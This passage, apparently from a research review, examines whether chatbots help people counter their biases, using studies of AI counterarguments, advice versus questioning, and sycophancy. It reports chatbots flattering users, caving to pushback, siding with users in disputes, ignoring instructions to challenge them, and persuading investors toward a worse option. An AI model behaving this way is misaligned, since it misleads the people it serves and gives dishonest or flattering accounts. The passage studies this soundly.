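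This doesn't show that AI arguments are especially powerful. The experiment had no group that read the same arguments from a human, which might have changed just as many minds. It also had no group that answered twice without reading any arguments. Some people might have changed their answer to a hard moral problem just because they were asked again, particularly after an experimenter reminded them of their first answer and had them read the case against it aloud.

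Tamura and colleagues compare their result with earlier research in which people typically gave other people's advice a weight of only 20 to 30%. But the earlier figure measures how far people move towards the advice, while Tamura and colleagues' figure is the share of people who crossed the midpoint of a scale. Someone nearly undecided could cross it by moving only slightly.

The experiments in *A moral Turing test* (2026) did include human-written text. Participants read justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by LLMs. They identified the source more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and overall they agreed with both kinds about equally. That suggests an LLM's reasons are about as acceptable as a person's. But participants were reading justifications for choices, not replies to something they had just said.

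The lack of a right answer to check against is a bigger problem for judging whether the counterarguments helped. The researchers had prepared a case for each side, and everyone saw the one that opposed their first answer. If people moved in both directions on the same problem, and one answer is right, the AI moved some of them towards it and others away from it. A manager who changes her mind after reading a chatbot's case for two office days may have corrected a blind spot, or she may have given up a sound policy because she couldn't think of a reply. To tell which happened, researchers need problems with answers they can check.

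### An AI devil's advocate in a group

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against whatever a group favours. The role is meant to prevent groupthink, where people agree too quickly because nobody wants to object. An AI seems suited to it because it has no career or friendships to risk by objecting.

Researchers had already tried using LLMs to supply opposing arguments before 2025. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) cites a 2024 project in which Chiang and colleagues used an LLM as devil's advocate in groups that also had AI help with their decision. Other projects from the same period had LLMs present several opposing viewpoints as different characters. These projects used models that are now far out of date, so they are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

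de Jong and colleagues doubt that an AI makes a good challenger during the discussion itself. It has no beliefs or stake in the outcome, so its objections may feel artificial. When a developer says that she will leave if the manager requires four office days, the manager learns something about the consequences as well as hearing an argument. A chatbot can make the same point, but it won't be the one resigning.

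The opposite problem is that group members may treat the AI as an authority and stop checking its arguments. In an earlier experiment that de Jong and colleagues cite, an LLM that sided with the majority reduced the number of people needed to make someone conform. An AI that argues for the minority might similarly help a lone dissenter, but that experiment doesn't show whether it would. If everyone on the manager's team asks the same chatbot for objections before a meeting, they may all bring the same ones.

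### The case for arguing one side

Not everyone agrees that people should argue against themselves. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and evaluate their arguments, rather than to help individuals find the truth on their own. On this view, looking mainly for evidence that supports your own side can be an efficient way to divide the work. The manager looks for the best reasons to choose four days, her developers look for the best reasons to choose two, and each side looks for flaws in the other's case. Both sides search harder than one person trying to be neutral would.

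The argument holds only if the people involved disagree, share an interest in finding the right answer, and examine each other's reasons critically. If everyone agrees, one-sided arguments go unchallenged and the group can make a worse decision.

de Jong and colleagues build a procedure on this theory. People first come up with their ideas alone. An LLM then helps them make the case for those ideas as clear and persuasive as possible, with some light affirmation so that they feel committed to it. Finally, the LLM raises likely objections, so that they can prepare for a discussion with other people. The purpose of this last step is to help them defend their position, and it is the other people who decide whether the position holds up.

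A chatbot user often has nobody to do that. Someone who works out her views on office policy with a chatbot and then announces them the next morning has skipped the stage meant to catch her errors. The manager has colleagues who object, but if the chatbot that read her plans was right, she treats their objections as reluctance to change. A more polished case for four days would make her even harder to argue with. The procedure would suit a team that argues openly much better than her.

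The proposal is also a position paper with no experiment to support it. Affirmation is its least convincing part, because chatbots already tend to agree with users too much. But de Jong and colleagues and Zhi and colleagues, starting from different theories, both recommend that people think on their own before using the AI.

Arguing only one side can also work against a person's own bias if she argues for the side she opposes. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 people argue either for their own position on a divisive political issue or for the opposite one, in a debate or in writing. Arguing the opposite side shifted people's stance, and the shift remained at a follow-up about two weeks later. It also reduced their hostility towards opponents, but that effect lasted only among those who had debated.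 As with the moral problems, a change in stance isn't necessarily a move towards the truth.

The manager could try this by arguing for two office days herself while the chatbot defends four. She would then have to find the arguments, as people did in the older "consider the opposite" experiments, and the chatbot would only test them.

### A weak request and a better one

Suppose the manager writes, "I want my team back in the office four days a week, but a few developers are resisting. What are some counterarguments?" A chatbot might reply that commuting takes time, that some people concentrate better at home and that morale could suffer. These points may be true, but they would apply to almost any office. She has also told the chatbot what she wants and described the developers who disagree as "resisting".

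That wording can affect the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political topics using different wordings of the same question. Replacing one side's preferred terms with the other's moved the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and building one side's assumptions into the question moved it by 1.14. The change of terms alone reversed which side the model supported in about 17% of comparisons with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and about 4% with the three closed models. Stating a political ideology also shifted the answers more than any other detail about the user.

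A better approach would be for the manager to write down her own view first, with her reasons and how sure she is. She could then start a new conversation, attach the relevant records and ask:

"A team of 12 software developers is choosing between two and four required office days a week. I have attached last year's delivery dates, resignations and staff survey. Make the case for two days as the developers who favour it would make it. Give at most three arguments, strongest first. For each, cite the evidence it depends on and say what would show it is wrong. Leave out any argument the records don't support."

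This time the AI might reply that three of last year's four resignations came from people with long commutes, and that deliveries were no later in months when most of the team worked from home. The manager can check both claims against the records. She could also run a small Ideological Turing Test by showing the case to one of the developers who hold the opposing view and asking whether it is the argument they would make and what is missing from it.

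Researchers have tested some features of the better request, though mostly in other settings.

| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Forming a view before asking | Zhi and colleagues found that people who got the AI late wrote more balanced essays, but they did not tell people to ask for counterarguments |
| Neutral wording, with no hint of her opinion | *Framing the Narrative* shows that wording changes models' answers, but did not test whether neutral wording improves users' judgement |
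| The case as its supporters would make it | Brand and colleagues measured how well people can do this, but did not test LLMs |
| At most three arguments | Long lists backfired when people had to write them, but may not when people only read them |
| Evidence for each argument, and what would show it is wrong | None of these experiments tested this |
| Permission to leave out unsupported arguments | None of these experiments tested this |

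None of these experiments compared the two requests as a whole, either. A fair comparison would give each request to a different group of people working on a problem with a known answer, then check which group came closer to that answer.

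## Correcting or questioning a person during a decision

Suppose the manager has spent £40,000 on a scheduling system that works badly and then finds a free one that works better. She is inclined to keep the old system because of what it cost. A chatbot could tell her to switch and explain that she can't get the £40,000 back whichever system she uses. Or it could ask what she would choose if the old system had been free, and let her work out the answer herself.

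Chatbots usually give an answer when someone asks for help. *Thinking Assistants* (2023) proposed AI assistants that would mainly ask questions instead, and described one for students and junior researchers choosing a research direction. Questions leave the reasoning to the person, so she may notice a mistake herself. But questions won't help much if she lacks a fact she needs, and she may answer all of them without noticing the mistake.

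### A trial of both designs

The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy specialising in behaviour change, compared the two designs in August 2025. Its *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports results for 3,793 adults in the UK and US, who worked through short scenarios online.

BIT randomly assigned people to four groups. The first had no AI. The second could click for advice from "Pip", a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third had to send Pip at least one message before answering each question, and the message box already contained a request for help. Pip could recommend answers to the second and third groups. The fourth group also had to send a message, but BIT had instructed their version of Pip to ask open-ended questions instead of offering solutions, though it could still name common decision-making traps.

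To measure a bias, BIT randomly split each group in half and gave each half a slightly different version of a scenario. The difference between versions should not have affected a sensible person's answer, so BIT treated the gap between the two halves' answers as the size of the bias.

In the sunk-cost scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that the local library was offering a better room for free. Half had paid a £300 fee that they couldn't get back, and half had paid only a £30 deposit. (Americans saw the same amounts in dollars.) A sunk cost can't be recovered whatever one decides, so it is not a reason to keep the hotel room.

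Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it happened to turn out. In the outcome-bias scenario, participants imagined being a taxi driver with two routes to the airport. According to an app, 11% of drivers arrive late on one route and 15% on the other. The participants had taken the better route last time and had either arrived on time or got stuck behind a truck, which made the passenger miss a flight. If the app's figures are reliable, a single bad trip is little reason to change routes.

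To test anchoring, BIT asked people how many babies are born in the US each day (about 9,900). It first asked them whether the number was above or below a figure, either 100 or 50,000, that it said it had picked at random.

The last of the four scenarios tested the decoy effect. Participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online bundle for $125. Half also saw a print-only subscription for $125, which is plainly worse than the bundle. Sellers add decoys like this to make the bundle look like a bargain.

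The table combines BIT's headline figures with gaps calculated from its regression results.

| Gap between the two versions | No AI | Optional advice | Compulsory advice | Compulsory questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: extra share keeping the hotel after paying £300 | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: extra share choosing the worse route after a missed flight | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
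| Anchoring: shift in the median estimate | about 24,000 | about 10,000 | about 2,000 | about 20,000 |
| Decoy: fall in the share choosing the $59 option | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |

Compulsory advice reduced the first three biases by more than chance would easily explain, but it made the decoy result worse. Optional advice had weaker effects, probably because some people never clicked. Any of the differences between the questioning group and the group without AI could be due to chance.

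### Better answers or a smaller gap

A smaller gap doesn't always mean better decisions, since the gap would also shrink if both halves made the same mistake. The hotel and the 15% route were the worse options in every version, so the share of people choosing them is more informative. These approximate shares also come from BIT's regressions, which seem to swap the labels for the two taxi versions, so the table follows the labels in BIT's main results.

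| Share choosing the worse option | No AI | Compulsory advice | Compulsory questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, after paying £30 | 23% | 16% | 30% |
| Hotel, after paying £300 | 52% | 32% | 53% |
| 15% route, after a smooth trip | 33% | 20% | 41% |
| 15% route, after a missed flight | 65% | 31% | 66% |

People who had to read Pip's advice chose better in all four cases. The questioning group did no better than people without AI after a missed flight or a £300 payment. It did worse in the two easier versions, which is the only reason the gaps between its results in the harder and easier versions look a little smaller.

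The questions may have made people doubt good answers. BIT's instructions to Pip suggested asking, "What if you looked at this from the opposite perspective?" This could help someone who is wrong, but someone who had sensibly picked the library might take it as a hint that she had missed something. Many people in this group dropped out, so the higher figures could also reflect who stayed.

In the sunk-cost scenario, people who had paid £30 still owed £270 if they kept the hotel, while people who had paid £300 owed nothing more. Future costs are a legitimate reason to switch, so part of the 29-point gap may not be bias.

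### Whether the advice showed anyone their bias

The births question is the clearest case of an AI simply supplying the answer. Among people who first saw the number 100, the median estimate was 589 without AI and about 8,800 with compulsory advice. They could have improved just as much by looking the figure up. BIT's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) similarly notes that the questioning group had no access to the correct figure. That group's median after seeing 100 was only about 300.

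More specific questions might have helped. Someone asked how many people live in the US and how long they typically live can divide about 340 million by 80 to get 4.25 million births a year, or about 11,600 a day. That estimate is fairly close and doesn't depend on the random number. Pip's suggested questions were mostly general ones about assumptions and perspectives, closer to the old request to be objective than to a specific task such as writing down one reason against an answer.

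Participants didn't need outside facts to choose between the two rooms or the two routes. In the sunk-cost scenario, Pip also explained that the library was better regardless of what they had spent. Some people may have recognised their mistake on reading this, and others may have just copied the recommendation, but both would have given the same answer. BIT later gave everyone two similar problems without AI and found no clear difference between the groups. The advice improved people's decisions at the time, but there is no good evidence that it revealed a blind spot.

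The two versions of Pip also differed in more than one way. One gave facts, reasons and a recommendation, while the other asked questions and withheld all three. To find out which difference mattered, researchers would need to test a chatbot that recommends an answer without explaining it, and another that explains the bias without recommending anything. They could also test one that asks questions and shares the relevant facts.

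### Advice that names a bias and repeats it

The decoy result is odd because, without AI, adding the print-only decoy did not lead more people to choose the bundle, so there was no ordinary decoy effect to correct. The share choosing the $59 subscription fell by 10 points only because some people chose the decoy. BIT still used this fall as its measure, since both of the other options cost $125.

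With compulsory advice, about 85% of people chose the $59 subscription when there was no decoy, but only 55% did when there was one. BIT's user testing suggests why. With the decoy present, Pip could correctly explain that the decoy pushed people towards the bundle, and then recommend the bundle as the most logical choice. Without it, Pip could treat the $125 price as an anchor and steer people towards the cheaper option, which BIT considers a misuse of the concept of anchoring.

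Either subscription could be the right choice, depending on how much someone wants a printed magazine. But adding a print-only option that nobody should want is no reason to switch between them. Even if the manager's chatbot correctly identifies a bias in her reasoning, she still needs to check whether its recommendation follows from the explanation.

### More consistent answers to two moral problems

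The one clear effect of the questioning version of Pip was to narrow the gap in approval between two trolley problems. BIT gave everyone versions of the problems from the study of older adults, one about switching a train to another track and one about shoving a man in front of it. Without AI, about 85% approved of the switch and 14% of the shove, a gap of 71 points. In the questioning group, 83% approved of the switch and 27% of the shove, a gap of 56 points. Direct advice made no clear difference.

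BIT suggests that Pip's questions made people consider what the two problems have in common. However, its regression compares people who saw the switch problem first with people who saw the shove problem first. If the regression uses each person's first answer, people gave those answers before reading the other problem, so they could not have compared the two.

More consistent answers aren't necessarily better. BIT points out that shoving the man uses him as a means of stopping the train, an important difference in some moral theories. The gap shrank because more people approved of the shove, which is an improvement only if they had been wrong to reject it.

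### How much the dropouts matter

Among people who started the trial, the completion rate was 94% without AI, 83% with optional advice, 70% with compulsory advice and 65% with compulsory questions. The median participant finished in about 6 minutes without AI and nearly 10 minutes in the two compulsory groups.

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but this much dropout can make them differ by the end. If impatient people are more prone to bias, and many of them quit when they had to use a chatbot, the compulsory-advice group would look less biased even if the advice did nothing. The people who finished were similar across groups in age, education and other measured characteristics, but BIT can't rule out differences in things it didn't measure, such as patience.

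Dropout alone is unlikely to explain the taxi result, even under worst-case assumptions. If everyone who finished with compulsory advice would also have finished without AI, then about 26% of those who finished without AI would have quit if given compulsory advice (1 − 70/94). If all of those people chose the worse route after the missed flight, leaving them out would lower the share choosing that route without AI from 65% to 53%, which is still far above the 31% among people who got advice.

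The hotel result is less reliable. Among people who had paid £300, the same calculation lowers the figure without advice from 52% to 35%, compared with 32% with advice, so in the worst case dropout could account for nearly all of the improvement. BIT's own worst-case limits apply to the change in the gap between versions, which is harder to estimate. BIT concludes that some results on each task could shrink substantially or even reverse.

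BIT's appendix also contains a small error. It lists the group sizes after removing the fastest 5% of participants from each group as 1,163, 1,081, 862 and 750, which add up to 3,856 instead of 3,793. The 1,081 for optional advice must be wrong, because only 1,072 people in that group finished. Changing it to 1,018 makes the total exactly 3,793, so this looks like a typing mistake that swapped two digits. It doesn't change the results.

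### Direct advice can also mislead

If people benefit from advice because they follow it, we would expect them to follow bad advice too. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested this with a choice between two providers of an index fund, an investment that tracks a market. One provider charged less for each purchase and the other charged a lower management fee. For any given amount invested, one provider left the investor with more money however the market moved, but it was hard to tell which.

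Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. The researchers then had a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promote one of the two providers, chosen at random. When it promoted the better provider, 87% of investors chose correctly, but when it promoted the worse one, only 34% did. The model could tell which provider was better, answering correctly in 99% of 1,000 test cases where the researchers simply asked it.

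These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate direct advice must be to help. If a chatbot recommends the right option a fraction q of the time, the share of correct choices is 87.2% × q + 34.4% × (1 − q). Without advice, 63.7% of people were right, so the chatbot improves on that only if q is above about 55%. In this task, a chatbot that was right 99% of the time would help a great deal, while one that guessed would do harm. However, GPT-5 mini was trying to persuade people whether it recommended the right option or the wrong one, and an honest chatbot that made a mistake might be less convincing.

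Telling investors that the chatbot came from their bank, and that the bank's side could earn a bonus from their choice, did not clearly reduce its influence. Human advisers without professional training also swayed investors in both directions, but less strongly.

Advice has less effect on some other decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or decide without advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. People may already know what they want to do about a donation, whereas the investors faced a calculation that many of them couldn't do.

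People can also follow advice that doesn't help them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being.

### Questions before a group discussion

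A chatbot's questions may be more useful when people have to explain their views to others. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group used text chat to discuss one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

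Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and think about how an opponent might reason. The researchers told it to stay neutral and not to push anyone to change their mind. Others spent the same time writing answers to similar questions without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

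An LLM then scored every relevant message for qualities such as how well the writer justified a claim and whether they treated counterarguments with respect. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and groups that had reflected in writing (d = 0.27). Written reflection alone had no clear benefit over the video.

Cohen's d is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores typically vary within each condition. If group scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, a d of 0.31 would be a difference of 0.62 points. Li and colleagues calculate that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot group would beat a randomly chosen video group about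 59% of the time.

The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members disagreed at the start (d = 0.38 compared with the video). In the 88 groups without opposing views, the three conditions had similar scores. A chatbot that helps people imagine an opponent may not do much when no one in the discussion disagrees.

These scores measure the quality of discussion, not whether anyone was right. A well-justified and respectful argument for a false claim would score highly, and none of the policies had an agreed correct answer. Opinions also moved by about the same total amount in all three conditions, but people who used the chatbot made more of their changes before the discussion began.

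Gemma 4 was both the chatbot and the main scorer, so it might have given higher scores to the kind of reasoning it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's, had people check 108 messages, and judged the scoring reliable.

Participants who reflected in writing rated their own understanding of the policy lower than those who watched the video, but they also took more extreme positions. People can apparently notice gaps in their knowledge without becoming more moderate. The chatbot group did not report the same drop in understanding, but its members rated their understanding of their opponents' reasons slightly higher than the other two groups did.

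### When a questioning chatbot does something else

A career-planning trial found less benefit from conversation. Participants reflected over four days, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering nearly identical questions in a written survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies, chatbot users ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and more doubtful about them than survey users.

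*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 17,930 turns of conversation from the two studies to find out why. The chatbot had instructions not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. It did follow rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. A user who asks a chatbot to question her reasoning may likewise get a pleasant conversation with few real challenges, and she will see no sign on the screen that it has ignored her request.

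The praise had no measurable link to how people ended up, but pressure to decide did. The survey asked for each decision once, but the chatbot asked again when people hesitated, and those it pressed most reported the most doubt at the end. The pressure may have caused the doubt, but people who were already unsure would also have hesitated more and so been asked again more often. Doubt could also be appropriate if someone's plan was poor, and the trial did not measure the plans' quality.

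In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) had an LLM use guided questions to teach people about intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. In a randomised trial with 400 people, the scores of those who had this conversation rose by 0.26 points on a seven-point humility questionnaire, compared with 0.07 for people who discussed something else. The difference was still there two weeks later.

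But people rated their own humility shortly after a conversation about why humility is good, so some may have learned which answers sounded humble. Even if they did accept that they could be wrong, the questionnaire doesn't measure whether they became better at finding their mistakes.

Two other experiments did test performance. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three designs meant to make people think more, one of which gave guided hints. Among 85 participants, the standard chatbot produced high ratings of understanding but the least learning. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from an AI made people's decisions more accurate but made people worse at judging when to rely on the AI. The researchers think the questions made people more sceptical, which would lead them to reject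 some correct suggestions along with the wrong ones.

### Commenting on reasoning the person has already written

A chatbot can both give an answer and ask questions. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 21 people choose investments for a cautious 40-year-old. Each person used two AI tools. One recommended funds, and the other asked people to write down what they planned to buy or sell and why, then added comments in their text.

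When an AI tool commented on people's own reasoning, they made slightly better investment decisions than when they were given recommendations, and the comments fitted better with how they were already thinking. Recommendations took less mental effort to use and gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split over which tool they preferred. The study had only 21 people, so the difference in results is weak evidence. Commenting also has a practical advantage because the manager would have to write "we have already spent £40,000 on it" as a reason for keeping the old system, and the chatbot could then respond to that reason instead of guessing her reasons.

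## AI that agrees with its user, and users who discount disagreement

The manager can write down her reasons and ask a chatbot to comment, but the comments are of little use if they depend on what she hopes to hear. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when the evidence doesn't warrant it. Agreeing with her when she is right isn't sycophantic, but she can't tell the two kinds of agreement apart by reading the comments.

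A sycophantic model may accept a false claim, drop a correct answer when the user objects, or overpraise the user's work, as ChatGPT did with Willison's tools. It may also take the user's side in a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, call this social sycophancy and point out that a model can do it while contradicting the user. If the manager writes that she probably handled a meeting badly, the reply "you did nothing wrong" contradicts her but may still be what she wanted to hear.

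### Where the tendency comes from

Companies usually train a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from examples of good replies to requests. Companies then often add preference training, in which people compare pairs of replies and the model learns to write the kind they prefer.

Training a model on people's preferences can reward it for agreeing with them. Suppose people rate comments on their own project plans, and they choose "your dates look realistic" over "two of your dates look too early" more often than the plans deserve. Training on those ratings teaches the model to reassure people whether or not their dates are realistic. Earlier researchers found that people often prefer well-written sycophantic replies, and this became the usual explanation for sycophancy.

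Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every copy, which gave nine comparisons of scores before and after preference training. In all nine, the score before was at least 92% of the score after. Preference training raised the score in only four, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

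In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that two kinds of sycophancy start at different stages of training. When a question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models that had only been through pre-training shifted towards B. They shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when the user objected to an answer without giving a reason, these models mostly kept it. Every model with later training gave up its answer more often than the pre-trained model it came from.

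The two teams' results conflict on this last point, because the pre-trained models that Yang and colleagues tested gave up correct answers more often than the finished ones did. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues' simulated users added arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used only a plain objection. Both teams tested models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, approval from users is probably only one source of sycophancy, and it doesn't seem to be the main one in these open models.

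Companies can also train models to be less sycophantic. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a document that records that OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and a training reward designed to reduce sycophancy.

### How agreement can pass for evidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that an AI can mislead a user without saying anything false. In the paper's model, a perfectly rational user tells an AI what she currently believes and asks for more evidence. The AI gives her genuine examples that it picked to fit her belief, but she assumes it picked them without regard to what she believes.

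Suppose a user is trying to work out which of two rules is true and thinks them equally likely. She says she favours the first, and the AI shows her an example that is ten times as likely under the first rule as under the second. Her odds on the first rule go from even to 10 to 1, so her belief in it rises from 50% to 91%. A second example of the same kind raises the odds to 100 to 1 and her belief to 99%. If she had named the second rule, two equally strong examples for that rule would have made her 99% sure of it instead.

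Now suppose 1,000 people do this, and half name the first rule and half name the second. After two examples, 500 people are 99% sure of the first rule and 500 are 99% sure of the second. The average belief in the first rule is still 50%, where it started, but half the people are now almost certain of a false rule.

The general proof is short. Let p(h) be a user's belief in a hypothesis h, and suppose users name each hypothesis as often as they believe it. If a user names h\*, the AI shows her an example d with probability p(d | h\*). Averaged over everything users might name, the chance of seeing d is

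m(d) = Σ p(d | h\*) p(h\*).

By Bayes' rule, a user who sees an example d changes her belief in h to p(d | h) p(h) / m(d). Her average new belief is the sum of this value over all possible examples, each weighted by m(d), the chance of seeing d. The m(d) terms cancel, leaving p(h) × Σ p(d | h). The probabilities of all possible examples under h add up to 1, so her average new belief equals her old one, p(h).

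If the AI ignored what she believed and drew its examples from the real world, the terms would not cancel. With enough examples, her belief would settle on the true hypothesis, provided it was one she was considering.

The average stays the same only if users name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, and real people may name the one they think most likely more often than that. If everyone started out 70% confident in the first rule and named it, a single example that fit would raise everyone's confidence to 96%. A widely shared prejudice could therefore grow stronger across a whole population without new evidence for it.

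### A test with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, using a version of a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. They guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence that followed the rule, and they guessed again. Each person saw three sequences in all.

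The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the second and third sequences. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by 2", one version would show a sequence that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12, and another would show one that didn't, such as 2-8-14. The default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
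|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| By default, with no instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was designed to confirm their guesses, and became more confident. Random sequences made people five times as likely to find the rule. More people dropped out of the random group than the other groups, but even if every dropout had failed, the random group's success rate would still have been about 25%.

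The sequences people saw mattered more than flattery, which doesn't seem to have caused the problem. In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of participants found the rule, no worse than with the default chatbot.

Sequences chosen to prove people wrong helped only half as much as random ones, probably because the chatbot aimed them at a single guess. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by 2", but it still goes up in equal steps, so someone who sees it may switch to "goes up by the same amount each time", which is also wrong. A random sequence such as 18-4-10 rules out both guesses. People had only two new sequences to learn from, so those who had to give up their wrong guesses one at a time could easily run out of chances.

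An AI that always opposes the user also chooses its evidence according to what she believes. If the manager thinks working from home delays projects, she would get a selected sample whether she asked for cases where it did or cases where it didn't. She would learn more from a list of all last year's projects, with the number of office days and the delivery date for each.

The puzzle was abstract, and the typical participant finished it in under six minutes. People have stronger views about their work or politics, and nobody has yet shown that the effect is the same size for those views. The default chatbot may also have interpreted a participant's stated guess as a request for more of the same, which would be more a misunderstanding than sycophancy.

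### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues studied people's conflicts with others, which people care about more. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one of these posts. The models gave the opposite verdict in 51% of cases on average.

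They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute like these and read an AI reply that either supported them or sided with the forum. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, people who got the supportive AI rated themselves as more in the right, by about 2 points in the imagined dispute and 1 point in the real one. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. This may be partly because the supportive AI was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

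Rathje and colleagues (2025) reported similar effects for political opinions. According to Batista and Griffiths's summary, short conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterward.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems over three weeks with an agreeing, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to use no AI. They included the neutral version because comparing only the other two can't show which one changed people's minds. People with the agreeing AI felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not clearly more certain than those with the neutral one. The agreeing and neutral groups also didn't differ clearly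 in intellectual humility, or in how far they rated themselves above the average person.

In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people blamed the other person in a conflict no more after a single conversation with an agreeing AI than after one with a neutral AI. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the critical AI making people less sure of themselves. If so, challenging people can make them question themselves, and it may not be enough for an AI to stop flattering them.

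### Why people choose the AI that agrees

Most people still prefer agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions without labels and then choose one to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeing AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said its advice was the most objective.

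In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people also rated the sycophantic AI's replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judges its models by user ratings or repeat visits would therefore have a reason to keep the sycophantic one.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how far approval and accuracy can diverge. They instructed GPT-5.4 mini to behave in different ways and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for wrong answers to factual questions. They also had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with the same versions of the model. The ratings in the table are out of 5.

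| Version of the model | Correct after pressure | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 4.41 | 4.26 |

A third version, instructed to agree even at the expense of accuracy, was right only 8.7% of the time after pressure. People did not rate it clearly worse than the ordinary version on satisfaction, trust or respect. All the versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions without pressure, so the instructions had changed how easily pressure changed the model's answers, not its general knowledge.

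People never saw the model yield on the factual questions, so they weren't knowingly choosing a less accurate model. The instructions also affected the model's tone, which people may have disliked more than its disagreement. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so the more accurate version had no measurable benefit to offset being less pleasant.

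### How people react when an AI disagrees

A chatbot's disagreement helps only if the user takes it seriously. People may discount an AI's opinion only when it disagrees with them, which would make them more confident over time whether or not they were right.

Two experiments suggest that people don't completely ignore disagreement from an AI. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, the challenging AI left people less certain than the agreeing one did. Naveed and Fain found no clear difference in the average change in confidence, but people lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. Disagreement seems to affect some people, but it's much clearer that most people don't enjoy it.

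Whether people argue back also affects how much an AI persuades them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds. Some people thought it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and were more persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but assume that an AI's mind is fixed, so they don't bother to argue. Arguing strengthens people's views by making them think of more reasons for them. When the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, those people argued more, and the AI lost much of its persuasive advantage.

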